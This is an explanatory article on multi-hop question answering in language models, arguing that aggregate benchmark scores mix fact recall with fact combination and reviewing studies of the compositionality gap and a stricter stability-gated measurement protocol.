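# Why aggregate benchmark scores can mislead about multi-hop reasoning in post-trained language models

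## What a multi-hop score adds together

Multi-hop question answering, a standard test of large language models, uses questions whose answers require combining two or more facts. Researchers run a model on a benchmark of hundreds or thousands of these questions and usually report an aggregate score, the share it answered correctly. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rise in this score may reflect not only better reasoning but also better retrieval of facts, memorised material, or habits that happen to suit the test. People tend to read the score as a measure of reasoning because no single remembered fact should be enough to answer any of the questions.

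### Serial and parallel questions

Which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died? This question is lightly reworded from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The answer depends on two atomic facts, the single facts that a multi-hop question combines. Their sub-questions are "How old was Tesla when he died?" and "Which element has atomic number 86?" The second can't be asked without the answer to the first, and a question with this dependence between its steps is a serial question. The number 86 is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links two steps. The term goes back to *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), whose example asks for the birthday of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. The bridge entity there is Thom Yorke.

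In a parallel question, the model recalls several independent facts and then compares or adds them. One example is "Which came first, the telephone or powered flight?", adapted from the opening example in *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026). The question names both inventions, so a model can recall the dates, 1876 for the telephone and 1903 for powered flight, in either order before comparing them. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) also distinguishes parallel questions from those where one step depends on another, but for systems that search a collection of documents. Such a system can fetch the populations of London and New York in one round of searching. To find the capital of a person's country of birth, it has to find the country before it can search for the capital.

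Some questions mix the two. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) includes a type that asks whether the directors of two named films come from the same country. Answering it takes two short serial chains and then a comparison.

The structure of a question affects the score. In the LessWrong post, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately without writing out any steps, correctly answered 89% of questions that asked for the sum of two recalled numbers and 60% of two-step serial questions. The two sets draw partly on different facts, so structure probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Benchmarks usually contain both kinds of question. HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, and when Yang, Qi and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 by hand, 42 required identifying a bridge entity before taking the second step. Two benchmarks with different mixtures can therefore give the same model quite different scores.

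### Test settings and marking

In closed-book testing, a model uses only what it learned in training. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models this way in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, using 1,433 questions from six benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 73.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and 53.9% of those from MuSiQue, another multi-hop benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, answered 25.3% and 9.2% correctly, respectively.

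In open-book testing, the facts or documents come with the question, or the model can search for them. HotpotQA has one setting that mixes the two necessary paragraphs with eight irrelevant ones, and a harder setting in which the system must find what it needs among the opening paragraphs of every Wikipedia article. Supplying documents can raise scores greatly. Yang, Song and colleagues wrote four-option questions about events of 2024, all later than the training data of the models they tested. Mistral-7B got 27.6% right closed-book, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 65.4% with retrieved passages.

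A tester also has to decide whether the model may write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called written reasoning or a chain of thought. If a model first writes that Tesla died at 86, the remaining step is a one-fact question about that number. Without written reasoning, the model has to complete both steps before its first word of output. A score from one setting is a poor guide to the score in the other, and the setting is not always easy to find in published results.

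A person or a program then has to mark the answers. In the traditional method, exact match, a program standardises capitals and punctuation and checks whether the answer is identical to the reference answer. A softer variant, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared both with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. Exact match correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, while the best of three language models acting as judges reached 0.85. Many of the errors were trivial, such as marking "93.5%" wrong because the reference was "93.5". In an extreme case, the model Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% on HotpotQA by exact match and 84.6% according to the best judge. Madhwal and colleagues used a model as judge for this reason, but exact match remains in use. From here on, "right" therefore means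 "marked right", and a model that learns to reply "radon" instead of "the element is radon, with atomic number 86" can gain many points without knowing more or reasoning differently.

### Kinds of post-training

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two stages in making a language model. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training is any training after that, and it takes several forms.

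- **Instruction tuning** trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards responses that people prefer.
- **Trace imitation** is supervised training on written reasoning produced by another model, usually a stronger one. The literature also calls it distillation.
- **Outcome-based reinforcement learning** has the model attempt a problem and rewards it when a check finds the final answer correct. The intermediate steps need no labels.

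*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) makes the same distinction in post-training for reasoning, between imitating worked solutions and learning from rewards. It criticizes most analyses of either method for relying on final accuracy alone.

*Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a current example of reward-based post-training. Its training set is all 90,447 HotpotQA training questions. The model can search Wikipedia over up to four turns before it answers, and the reward is the token F1 of its final answer, or zero if that falls below 0.3. The main results are exact-match scores on four multi-hop benchmarks. An improvement in these scores could come from better searching, better use of what the search found, or answers that match the expected wording more closely. Gains from trace imitation are just as hard to interpret, since a student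 model can learn its teacher's formatting and when to stop, as Li and colleagues note, along with anything useful about the problem.

### Taking the score apart

Suppose, then, that the setting and the marking are fixed. Any multi-hop score still breaks down as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy} ={} & P(\text{all facts available}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{all available}) \\
& + P(\text{some fact missing}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{some missing})
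\end{aligned}
$$

This is the law of total probability, so it holds for every model and every benchmark. In a closed-book test, a fact is available if the model can recall it when the question calls for it. In an open-book test, the fact has to be in the documents and the model has to find it there. (A model may state a fact when asked for it alone and lose it halfway through a longer question. Whether that counts as available is a real difficulty, and it matters a good deal once anyone tries to measure these quantities.)

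The last term covers right answers reached without all the facts. Some are guesses, and others rest on partial knowledge. For example, someone who knows that the telephone dates from the nineteenth century and the aeroplane from the twentieth can answer the question about them without knowing either exact date.

Suppose two invented models take a benchmark of two-fact questions. Each model recalls the two facts independently, and when it is missing at least one, it still answers correctly 5% of the time. Model X recalls each fact 95% of the time but, when it has both, combines them correctly only 60% of the time. Model Y recalls each fact only 75% of the time but combines them correctly 95% of the time. X recalls both facts on 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of questions. It answers 60% of those correctly, which contributes 54.15 percentage points to its score. Lucky answers on 5% of the remaining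 9.75% add about half a point.

| | Recalls each fact | Has both facts | Right, given both | Points from combining | Points from luck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 90.25% | 60% | 54.15 | 0.49 | 54.6% |
| Model Y | 75% | 56.25% | 95% | 53.44 | 2.19 | 55.6% |
| Model Y with better recall | 90% | 81.00% | 95% | 76.95 | 0.95 | 77.9% |

Models X and Y score one point apart. On a test of 2,417 questions, the size of MuSiQue's development set, each score would have a standard error of about one point, so nobody could tell the two models apart by their scores.

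Readers are most likely to misinterpret the bottom row. Y's recall rose from 75% to 90% per fact and its ability to combine facts did not change, yet its score rose from 55.6% to 77.9%. Someone who saw only the two scores, on a benchmark advertised as a test of multi-hop reasoning, would naturally conclude that the model had become better at reasoning. Yu and colleagues make the same complaint about how the field evaluates post-training, writing that a gain from recall "looks identical" to a gain from combination.

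*Thinking to Recall* (2026) describes a similar case in real models, which answer more factual questions correctly when they may write out their reasoning first. Questions labelled as multi-hop or as requiring reasoning gained no more than simple one-fact questions. They should have gained the most if writing helped mainly by letting a model break a complicated question into steps. The paper concludes that better recall accounts for most of the improvement.

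The invented figures are sensitive to their assumptions, of which independence is the weakest. A model that knows one fact about an obscure chemist probably knows others, and if Y always had either both facts or neither, its original score would be 72.5% instead of 55.6%. The rate of lucky answers depends heavily on the format. Few people would guess radon by chance, whereas random guessing on a four-option test succeeds about 25% of the time. Raising the rate from 5% to 25%, with the other original assumptions unchanged, moves X to 56.6% and Y to 64.4%. The identity holds in every case, but working out the quantities behind a score requires further measurements.

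### Why the difference matters

X and Y need different improvements. X mainly fails at combining, so perfect recall would raise its score only to 60%, while perfect combining would raise Y's only to 58.4%. Raising X's combining rate or Y's recall rate to 95% would bring that model's score to 86.2%, since the two models would then have the same rates. A developer who chose the wrong improvement based on the aggregate score could spend a lot to gain only three to five points.

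Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, produced both faults under controlled conditions. They had small models answer easy pieces of a problem, joined the answers by a fixed rule, and trained the models on the results as labels for harder problems. For routes through a chain of rooms, the joining rule was sound, so the results depended on the quality of the pieces. A model that started out solving 79.9% of single rooms ended with an average of 19.4% on chains of two to thirteen rooms, and one that started at 99.4% ended at 80.9%. For addition, the joining rule was at fault. The sums 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 are both correct, but joining them gives 33105 as the answer to 1160 + 2245, which is really 3405. More accurate pieces could not have corrected that label, but training recovered when they removed the cases with a carry across the join. These errors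 arose in building training data rather than in a model answering a question, but the two faults are the same, and the remedy likewise depends on which one is present.

Failures of recall may need more than one remedy. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. If a fact was never stored, they recommend larger models or broader training data; if it was stored, they recommend post-training that helps the model use what it already has. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases either.

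The two faults also lead to different predictions about questions the benchmark did not contain. If both models are given the relevant facts, as a good search tool would provide, X should score 60% and Y 95%. If the test stays closed-book but requires four facts instead of two, X should fall to 49.8% and Y to 33.5%, even assuming that combining four facts is no harder than combining two. A company building a system on top of its own documents would therefore want Y, and one that needs closed-book answers to questions that require more facts would do better with X, but neither could tell this from the original scores, which are a point apart.

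Researchers disagree about which part of the identity matters most for real models. Yu and colleagues, like earlier work on the compositionality gap (the rate of wrong answers among questions for which a model answers every sub-question correctly), hold that models fail to combine facts they know. Calderon and colleagues argue that models have stored most of the facts but fail to recall them. Others suspect that many right answers need no multi-step reasoning, because a model can take a shortcut if the question's subject and its answer appeared together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues set out to exclude such shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The remaining view is that an overall score is enough, at least for strong models that are free to write out their reasoning.

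## The view that models fail to combine facts they know

A model may state that Shakira comes from Colombia and that Colombia's internet domain is .co, yet give the wrong answer when asked for the internet domain of Shakira's native country. If this happens often, low multi-hop scores largely reflect failures to combine facts, and teaching a model more facts will raise those scores only to a limited extent. The evidence for this view starts with tests of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022. Some of the best evidence now comes from experiments in which researchers control the facts a model has to combine.

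### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues named the problem in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They wanted questions that combined facts a model had probably seen often, in combinations it had probably never seen. Their test set, Compositional Celebrities, takes a famous person's country or year of birth and asks for a fact about that country or year. In a later audit, Yang, Kassner and colleagues list 8,693 questions of 17 types. Fourteen types use the country and ask for its capital, currency, calling code, name in Russian and so on. Three use the year and ask who won the Masters golf tournament, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, or who was US president. The country questions use 117 different countries as bridge entities, according to *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), which reused them.

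To compute the gap, a tester asks the two sub-questions and the full question separately. The tester then keeps only the cases where the model got both sub-questions right, and works out how many of those full questions it got wrong:

$$
\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{\text{both sub-questions right, full question wrong}}{\text{both sub-questions right}}
$$

This is one minus P(right | all available), provided that a right answer to a sub-question counts as having that fact available. Here are invented results for ten questions:

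| Questions | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Full question | Counts towards the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | right | yes, as successes |
| 5–6 | right | right | wrong | yes, as failures |
| 7 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 8–9 | wrong | right | wrong | no |
| 10 | right | wrong | wrong | no |

The aggregate score is 5 out of 10. The model got both sub-questions right in six cases but failed the full question in two of those, so the gap is 2/6, or 33%. Question 7 adds a point to the score but doesn't affect the gap. If a larger model answered all 20 sub-questions correctly but still failed a third of the full questions, its score would be about 67%, up from 50%, but its gap would still be 33%.

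Press and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared smaller and larger GPT-3 models. The Decoder, a news site that covered the paper, reported that the gap did not shrink as the models grew, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that larger models store and retrieve more facts but are no better at combining them.

They also tried a remedy, self-ask prompting. The model writes down a follow-up question, answers it, repeats this until it has what it needs, and then gives its final answer. It did significantly better this way than with direct prompts or ordinary chain-of-thought prompts. In one version Google supplied the answers to the follow-up questions, but the version without Google is better evidence for the view, because every fact in it came from the model. (Writing can also help a model recall a single fact, as *Thinking to Recall* found, so not all of the gain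 has to come from better combining.)

Writing out the reasoning can greatly improve accuracy. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions for which it had answered both sub-questions correctly. It got 7.6% right without written reasoning and 92.8% right with it, so the gap, meaning the share of these questions it got wrong, fell from 92% to 7%. The 7.6% figure is low largely because the bridge entity is a year in 96% of their question set. When the bridge entity was a country, GPT-4o got 84.5% right without written reasoning. The gap therefore depends on both the model and the questions, which makes gaps from different question sets hard to compare.

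The measure can also overstate how often models fail to combine facts. As Yu and colleagues point out, one right answer to a sub-question does not prove that the model will recall the fact again in the middle of a longer question. Suppose a model recalls any given fact on 80% of attempts, independently each time, and combines perfectly. Even after it has passed both sub-questions, it will recall both facts again only 64% of the time, so a tester would record a 36% gap that comes entirely from recall. Yu and colleagues use a stricter protocol that first checks each fact across rewordings. Several of the experiments below instead teach a model some facts so thoroughly that unsteady recall can't explain its failures.

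### Newer models

GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the view needs support from models that people might still use. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) represents two-step questions as one function applied after another. For example, if x is a book, f(x) is its author and g(f(x)) is the author's year of birth. Not all of its 18 tasks are about facts. Some involve translating a word's antonym into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the sum. The prompt gives ten example pairs of input and final answer, then a new input.

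The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed the full task in 20% to 100% of the cases where it could do every step, depending on the task. Across tasks, there was no correlation at all between how often it could do the steps and how often it also got the full answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
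|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models have a smaller gap here, unlike in the GPT-3 results, but with diminishing returns. The gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 than for the 70-billion-parameter one. The two reasoning models did not close the gap either, though they could write up to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) before answering.

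Many words have several reasonable antonyms, and exact-match marking accepts only one translated answer. The model also has to work out the rule from the examples, and a two-step rule is harder to spot than a one-step rule. Both features probably inflate these gaps somewhat.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) avoids the guessing of rules by asking ordinary questions, such as what year a film's director was born. The questions were built from chains of facts in Wikidata, and for each model, the researchers dropped any chain containing a fact that the model could not state when asked about it separately. With written reasoning switched off, large DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-fact questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more facts.

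The same models answered 100% of two-fact questions when the prompt stated the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name and mixed in 16 decoy chains, so the models could not fall back on memory or on a plausible guess. This result narrows the view a good deal. These models can connect two facts without writing anything down, and what they do unreliably is connect two facts that both have to come out of memory. (Facts in the prompt are not always enough either. Given a random network as a list of links, the three models could name a point exactly two links from a starting point only 9% to 40% of the time.)

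*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes three small models that could each recall nearly every fact in 20 hand-written chains but combined the facts correctly in only 11 or 12 of the chains. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, which shows that they had found the first fact but had not gone on to use it.

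### Facts supplied in documents

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave models the two documents needed to answer each question, sometimes in different languages. They took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, removed every one that the models could answer with a required document missing, and translated the rest into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. For the HotpotQA questions, they also asked the two sub-questions separately.

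They report that Google's Gemma-3-27B failed to combine facts in up to 18% of cases. This is the share of wrongly answered full questions for which the model had both sub-questions right, which is a different measure from the compositionality gap. In the ten-question table, that share is 2 out of 5, or 40%, while the gap is 33%. The 18% comes from the setting where everything was in Chinese. With mixed languages, the figure was between 5% and 11%.

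Read correctly, the result counts against this view. Even in the worst setting, more than four-fifths of the wrong answers came with at least one failed sub-question, so failing to combine known facts was not the main problem.

Meng and colleagues then took the questions where the model did fail to combine facts and led it through the sub-questions in order. Its average token F1 on these questions rose from about 7% to 40%, a larger gain than it made from a plain instruction to think step by step. The rise arguably should have been larger, because the answer to the last sub-question of a serial question is also the final answer, and the model had already got that right. Some of these supposed failures to combine may be correct answers in a form that the marking did not accept.

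Smaller models can fail even when the prompt is very simple. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch and tested them before any post-training. Three sentences in the prompt gave people's birth years, and each of three more sentences said that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model then had to give the birth year of someone from the second group. Guessing among the three years succeeds 33.3% of the time. The best models, 8-billion-parameter transformers, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared once the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

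Detkov and colleagues tested far larger models that had been post-trained, and either difference could explain why those models do so much better. Allen-Zhu suspects that the skill is hard to add late and recommends including simple two-step examples from early in pre-training.

### Facts that training never combined

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested how much such examples matter. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained small models from scratch on five differently worded biographies of each person. For one group of people, the training text could also include combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, while for the other group it contained only single facts. They then fine-tuned the models on questions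 about three-quarters of the first group and tested them on everyone else.

When the training text contained no combined facts about anyone, the model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-fact questions. Imperfect recall can't explain this gap, because a model that recalled each fact 97% of the time and combined them perfectly would get about 94% of two-fact questions right.

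Adding combined facts improved accuracy only on questions about the people in those facts. In the best of nine formats, accuracy on two-fact questions rose to 76% for people who appeared in combined facts but were left out of fine-tuning. For people who appeared in no combined facts, it stayed at 1% to 2% in every format. Some formats also reduced recall of single facts about this second group, to 37% in the worst case, so those runs are weaker evidence of a failure to combine facts. But in the best format recall was 82%, which should have allowed about 67% accuracy on two-fact questions.

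The form of the training text mattered too. Accuracy stayed at 2%, even for the first group, when the training sentences named the friend before giving the friend's birthday. It rose to 54% when they omitted the friend's name, or 71% in a more compact notation. The model seems to need practice at giving the birthday without first stating the friend's name, as the test requires. Training on combinations of two facts did not help the model combine three, where accuracy never rose above 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts. However, their largest model had only 774 million parameters, and their argument that more parameters would not help is untested in this setting.

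Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a similar experiment on full-sized models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They invented 693 chains in which one character is married to another, who was born in a made-up city. The fine-tuning data contained each individual fact in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, it also contained the combined question, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models by asking for the spouse's birthplace in the remaining 243 chains.

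The four models did well when they wrote out their reasoning but scored no better than chance when they didn't, even though they recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. For the two models where Balesni and colleagues could measure it, the probability of the correct city was about the same as that of a randomly chosen city, so the models had not made even partial progress towards the answer.

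The models could, however, combine invented facts to some extent if both appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a natural one, meaning one learned in pre-training. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written reasoning. The fictional people appear nowhere in the pre-training data, so no shortcut could have produced this result.

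That 20% score rules out the strongest version of the view, that models cannot combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate steps. But Llama knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, so it would have scored about 65% if it had combined every pair it knew. On these averages, it failed to combine roughly 70% of those pairs.

### Why the second lookup fails

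A language model passes text through a fixed stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", the model must first identify the performer as John Lennon and then look up his wife. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, propose that the first lookup sometimes finishes so late that the model has already passed the layers that hold the second fact.

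To find out when a model identifies Lennon, they copied its internal state at the word "*Imagine*" and inserted it into a different prompt that leads the model to describe whatever is inserted. If the model then described Lennon, the copied state must have contained information about him. They used this method on six models, comparing questions each model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. The bridge entity usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer emerged later, at the last word of the prompt. But the evidence that models identify the bridge entity too late is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On average, the entity appeared later in failures than in successes for four of the six models, and slightly earlier for the other two. The biggest relative delay was in Llama 3 8B, where it first appeared around layer 12 in failures and layer 9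 in successes.

Biran and colleagues' second experiment is more persuasive. They took the internal state from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer, and let the model continue, which gave it a second chance to use the early layers. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word they patched. Those figures are upper limits, because they counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which one to use. Even so, the models could produce many of these answers with no new facts and no further training.

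Earlier work also suggested that the second lookup is the weak one. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts. Descriptions such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" strengthened the internal signal for the person or thing described, here Stevie Wonder, about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they strengthened that signal artificially, the model's answer about the singer's mother moved towards the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother in about 60% of cases. Larger models were clearly better at the first step but no better at the second, which would explain why the gap in GPT-3 did not shrink with size.

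Lateness can't be the whole explanation, though. Balesni and colleagues note that if models stored facts at random depths, the two facts would be in a usable order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50% rather than at chance. They also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy without written reasoning stayed at chance. They suspect instead that the form in which a model learns to produce a name doesn't match the form in which it learns to read it. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns who Russ's spouse is, and to read "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. Nothing in this training teaches it to use the output form as an input.

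Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found good evidence for something like this view in an eight-layer model trained on artificial symbols. The model learned every individual fact but saw only some of them in combinations. It could later handle new combinations if the second fact had appeared in another combination, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only alone, accuracy stayed near chance.

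The model had correctly identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer, but the layers above failed to look up the second fact. Single-fact questions don't train the upper layers to do lookups, because the lower layers have already found the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. When Zhang and colleagues trained just the upper layers to do lookups from internal states, still using only single facts, performance on the failed combinations improved substantially. It also improved when they ran the model's input through the same layers twice, which is similar to building back-patching into the design.

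This account would fit the odd pattern in the experiments by Balesni and colleagues. The identity of Scala's creator is a natural fact, which may well have appeared in combination with other facts in Llama 3's pre-training data, whereas Hay's birthplace only ever appeared alone. The account also suggests why written reasoning helps so much. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of its input, and the second lookup can start from the first layer, as it would for any other single-fact question.

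However, models don't always reach the right answer this way. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 when it answered correctly. They found clear traces of a word's English antonym before the antonym's Spanish translation, but no trace of a film's director before the director's year of birth. Across tasks, the strength of these traces was only weakly related to accuracy. For some films, the model seems to retrieve the year without first identifying the director, so a mechanism that explains failures on one kind of question may not apply to another with the same structure.

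## A stricter test that first checks each fact is stable

The compositionality gap tests each fact only once, so it can count unsteady recall as a failure to combine facts. To reduce this error, Yu and colleagues use a double-gate protocol, which counts a question only if the model gives every fact correctly in several wordings and answers every sub-question correctly. They treat the remaining errors as mainly failures to combine facts.

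### One right answer is weak evidence

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put reworded questions to 13 models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. They discarded rewordings that had changed the meaning and switched off random sampling, so that any change in the answer had to come from the wording. Average accuracy mostly moved by five points or less, but this hid a lot of movement on individual questions. On one set of hard factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy went from 9.1% in the original wording to 6.8% by majority vote across wordings, while the verdict changed on 21.8% of the questions. The highest such figure for any model was about 23%. (For factual questions, a switch from a wrong answer to no answer also counts as a change, so these are not all facts that a model knew in one wording and lost in another.)

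Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked for the same unsteadiness inside models by measuring how much a model's internal state changes when a question is put in a new wording, format, context or language. Among the questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, they compared those where the state changed little with those where it changed a lot. When tested on forms not used in the measurement, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 83.8% of the questions with small changes correctly, but only 66.3% of those with large changes. The questions included mathematics and translations, so the figures don't transfer directly to reworded questions about dates. They do suggest that facts a model gets right once can differ considerably in reliability.

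Suppose a model combines facts perfectly but sometimes fails to recall them. Half of its two-fact questions rest on firm facts, which it recalls 99% of the time, and half on shaky ones, which it recalls 80% of the time. Each attempt at recall is independent. If the tester requires one right answer to each sub-question, the model will still fail about 15% of the full questions whose sub-questions it passed. If the tester also requires right answers to four rewordings of each fact, most of the shaky questions drop out and the failure rate falls to about 6%. The true rate of failed combination is zero, so the stricter test gets much closer to the truth but still overstates that rate.

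### The two gates

A question might ask a model to put four events in order: the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War. The protocol has three steps.

1. **Stability gate.** The tester asks for each of the four dates in four wordings, making 16 questions. If the model dates penicillin to 1928 three times and to 1945 once, that fact is unstable and the ranking question drops out.
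2. **Sub-question gate.** The tester asks the four sub-questions separately, and the model has to answer 1928, 1969, 1876 and 1918. One wrong date again removes the ranking question.
3. **Full question.** The tester asks for the order, which is telephone, end of the war, penicillin, moon landing. If the model has passed both gates and puts penicillin before the end of the war, the result is a residual composition failure.

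A question that drops out counts neither for nor against the model, even if the model ranks the events correctly. For questions of depth *d*, a number that depends on how many events they list, the residual failure rate is

$$
R(d) = \frac{\text{gate-passing questions answered wrongly}}{\text{all gate-passing questions}}
$$

If 40 questions pass both gates and the model gets 10 of them wrong, R is 25%. R has the same form as the compositionality gap, but questions must meet a stricter condition to be counted.

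Yu and colleagues then split the difference between two models, or between two versions of one model, into three parts. Write S for atomic stability and d₅₀ for the depth at which residual failure passes 50%, estimated by drawing a straight line between the depths tested. For models A and B, the three differences are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{atom}} &= S_A - S_B \\
\Delta_{\text{comp}}(d) &= R_B(d) - R_A(d) \\
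\Delta_{\text{depth}} &= d_{50,A} - d_{50,B}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each is positive when A is better. The second is a fair comparison only if the two models have similar stability, because a model with poor recall passes the gates only on questions whose facts it knows, and those questions may well be easier.

### A benchmark of dated events

The benchmark has 390 questions, which Yu and colleagues generated from 79 dated facts about political, scientific and cultural history. It contains four tasks:

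| Task | What the model has to do | Dates needed at depth *d* | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Compare two events more than 50 years apart | 2 | 30 |
| Ranking | Put *d* events in order | *d* | 90 |
| Successor | Say which of *d* events came after (or before) a reference event | *d* + 1 | 90 |
| Interval | Say which of *d* events fell between two others | *d* + 2 | 180 |

Pair questions exist only at depth 2, and the other tasks start at depth 4. Ranking and successor questions come at depths 4, 6 and 8. Interval questions also come at depths 7, 9 and 11, which Yu and colleagues group with 4, 6 and 8 when they compare tasks. A result for "depth 4" can therefore involve four to nine dates.

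Most of these questions are parallel, with no bridge entity to find, although Yu and colleagues use the terms "depth", "chains" and "hops". The explanations of why a second lookup fails therefore don't apply to them. A model that fails at depth 8 has failed to gather and compare at least eight dates, which is only weak evidence about whether it could follow a serial chain of eight steps.

Some of the questions may be faulty. An interval question is supposed to have one event inside the interval and decoys outside it. The example question asks which of four events occurred between the end of the First World War and the moon landing, but two of the options fall inside that interval: the discovery of penicillin (1928) and the Cuban Missile Crisis (1962). If many of the 180 interval questions have more than one correct option, and the reference answer names only one event, some of the recorded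 failures will be defensible answers. The example also includes the two boundary dates that the model was meant to recall.

The models answered closed-book, with instructions to write one to four sentences of reasoning and then an answer, or to reply that the evidence was insufficient if they were genuinely uncertain. Qwen3's longer reasoning mode was off, which affects its results considerably. Even the small allowance of reasoning affects the score, so R depends on the prompt as well as the model. On 122 questions whose facts had passed the stability gate, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 26.2% correctly with the standard prompt, 19.7% when told to give only an answer, and 15.6% with a plain prompt that specified no format. It declined to answer 3.3%, 25.4% and 45.9% of the questions, respectively.

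Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers, and one of the paper's authors checked a sample of 225 verdicts on three of the models. When Gemini accepted an answer, the author agreed 89% of the time. But Gemini accepted only 57% of the answers that the author considered right. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases, so Gemini probably did better on the benchmark as a whole. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting right answers inflates residual failure, and they call their rates upper bounds. Gemini also accepted 72% of the right answers from DeepHermes-3 but only 24% of those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An error that differs this much between models could distort comparisons between them as well as raise all the rates.

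### Similar recall, different results

Yu and colleagues applied the protocol to released models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the residual failure rate at each depth, and its last column is a straight-line estimate from those rates.

| Model | Stability | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 | Failure passes 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 78.9% | 100% | 3.8 |
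| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% | 3.3 |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 47.4% | 61.9% | 73.1% | 100% | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.8% | 25.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | too few questions | 3.6 |

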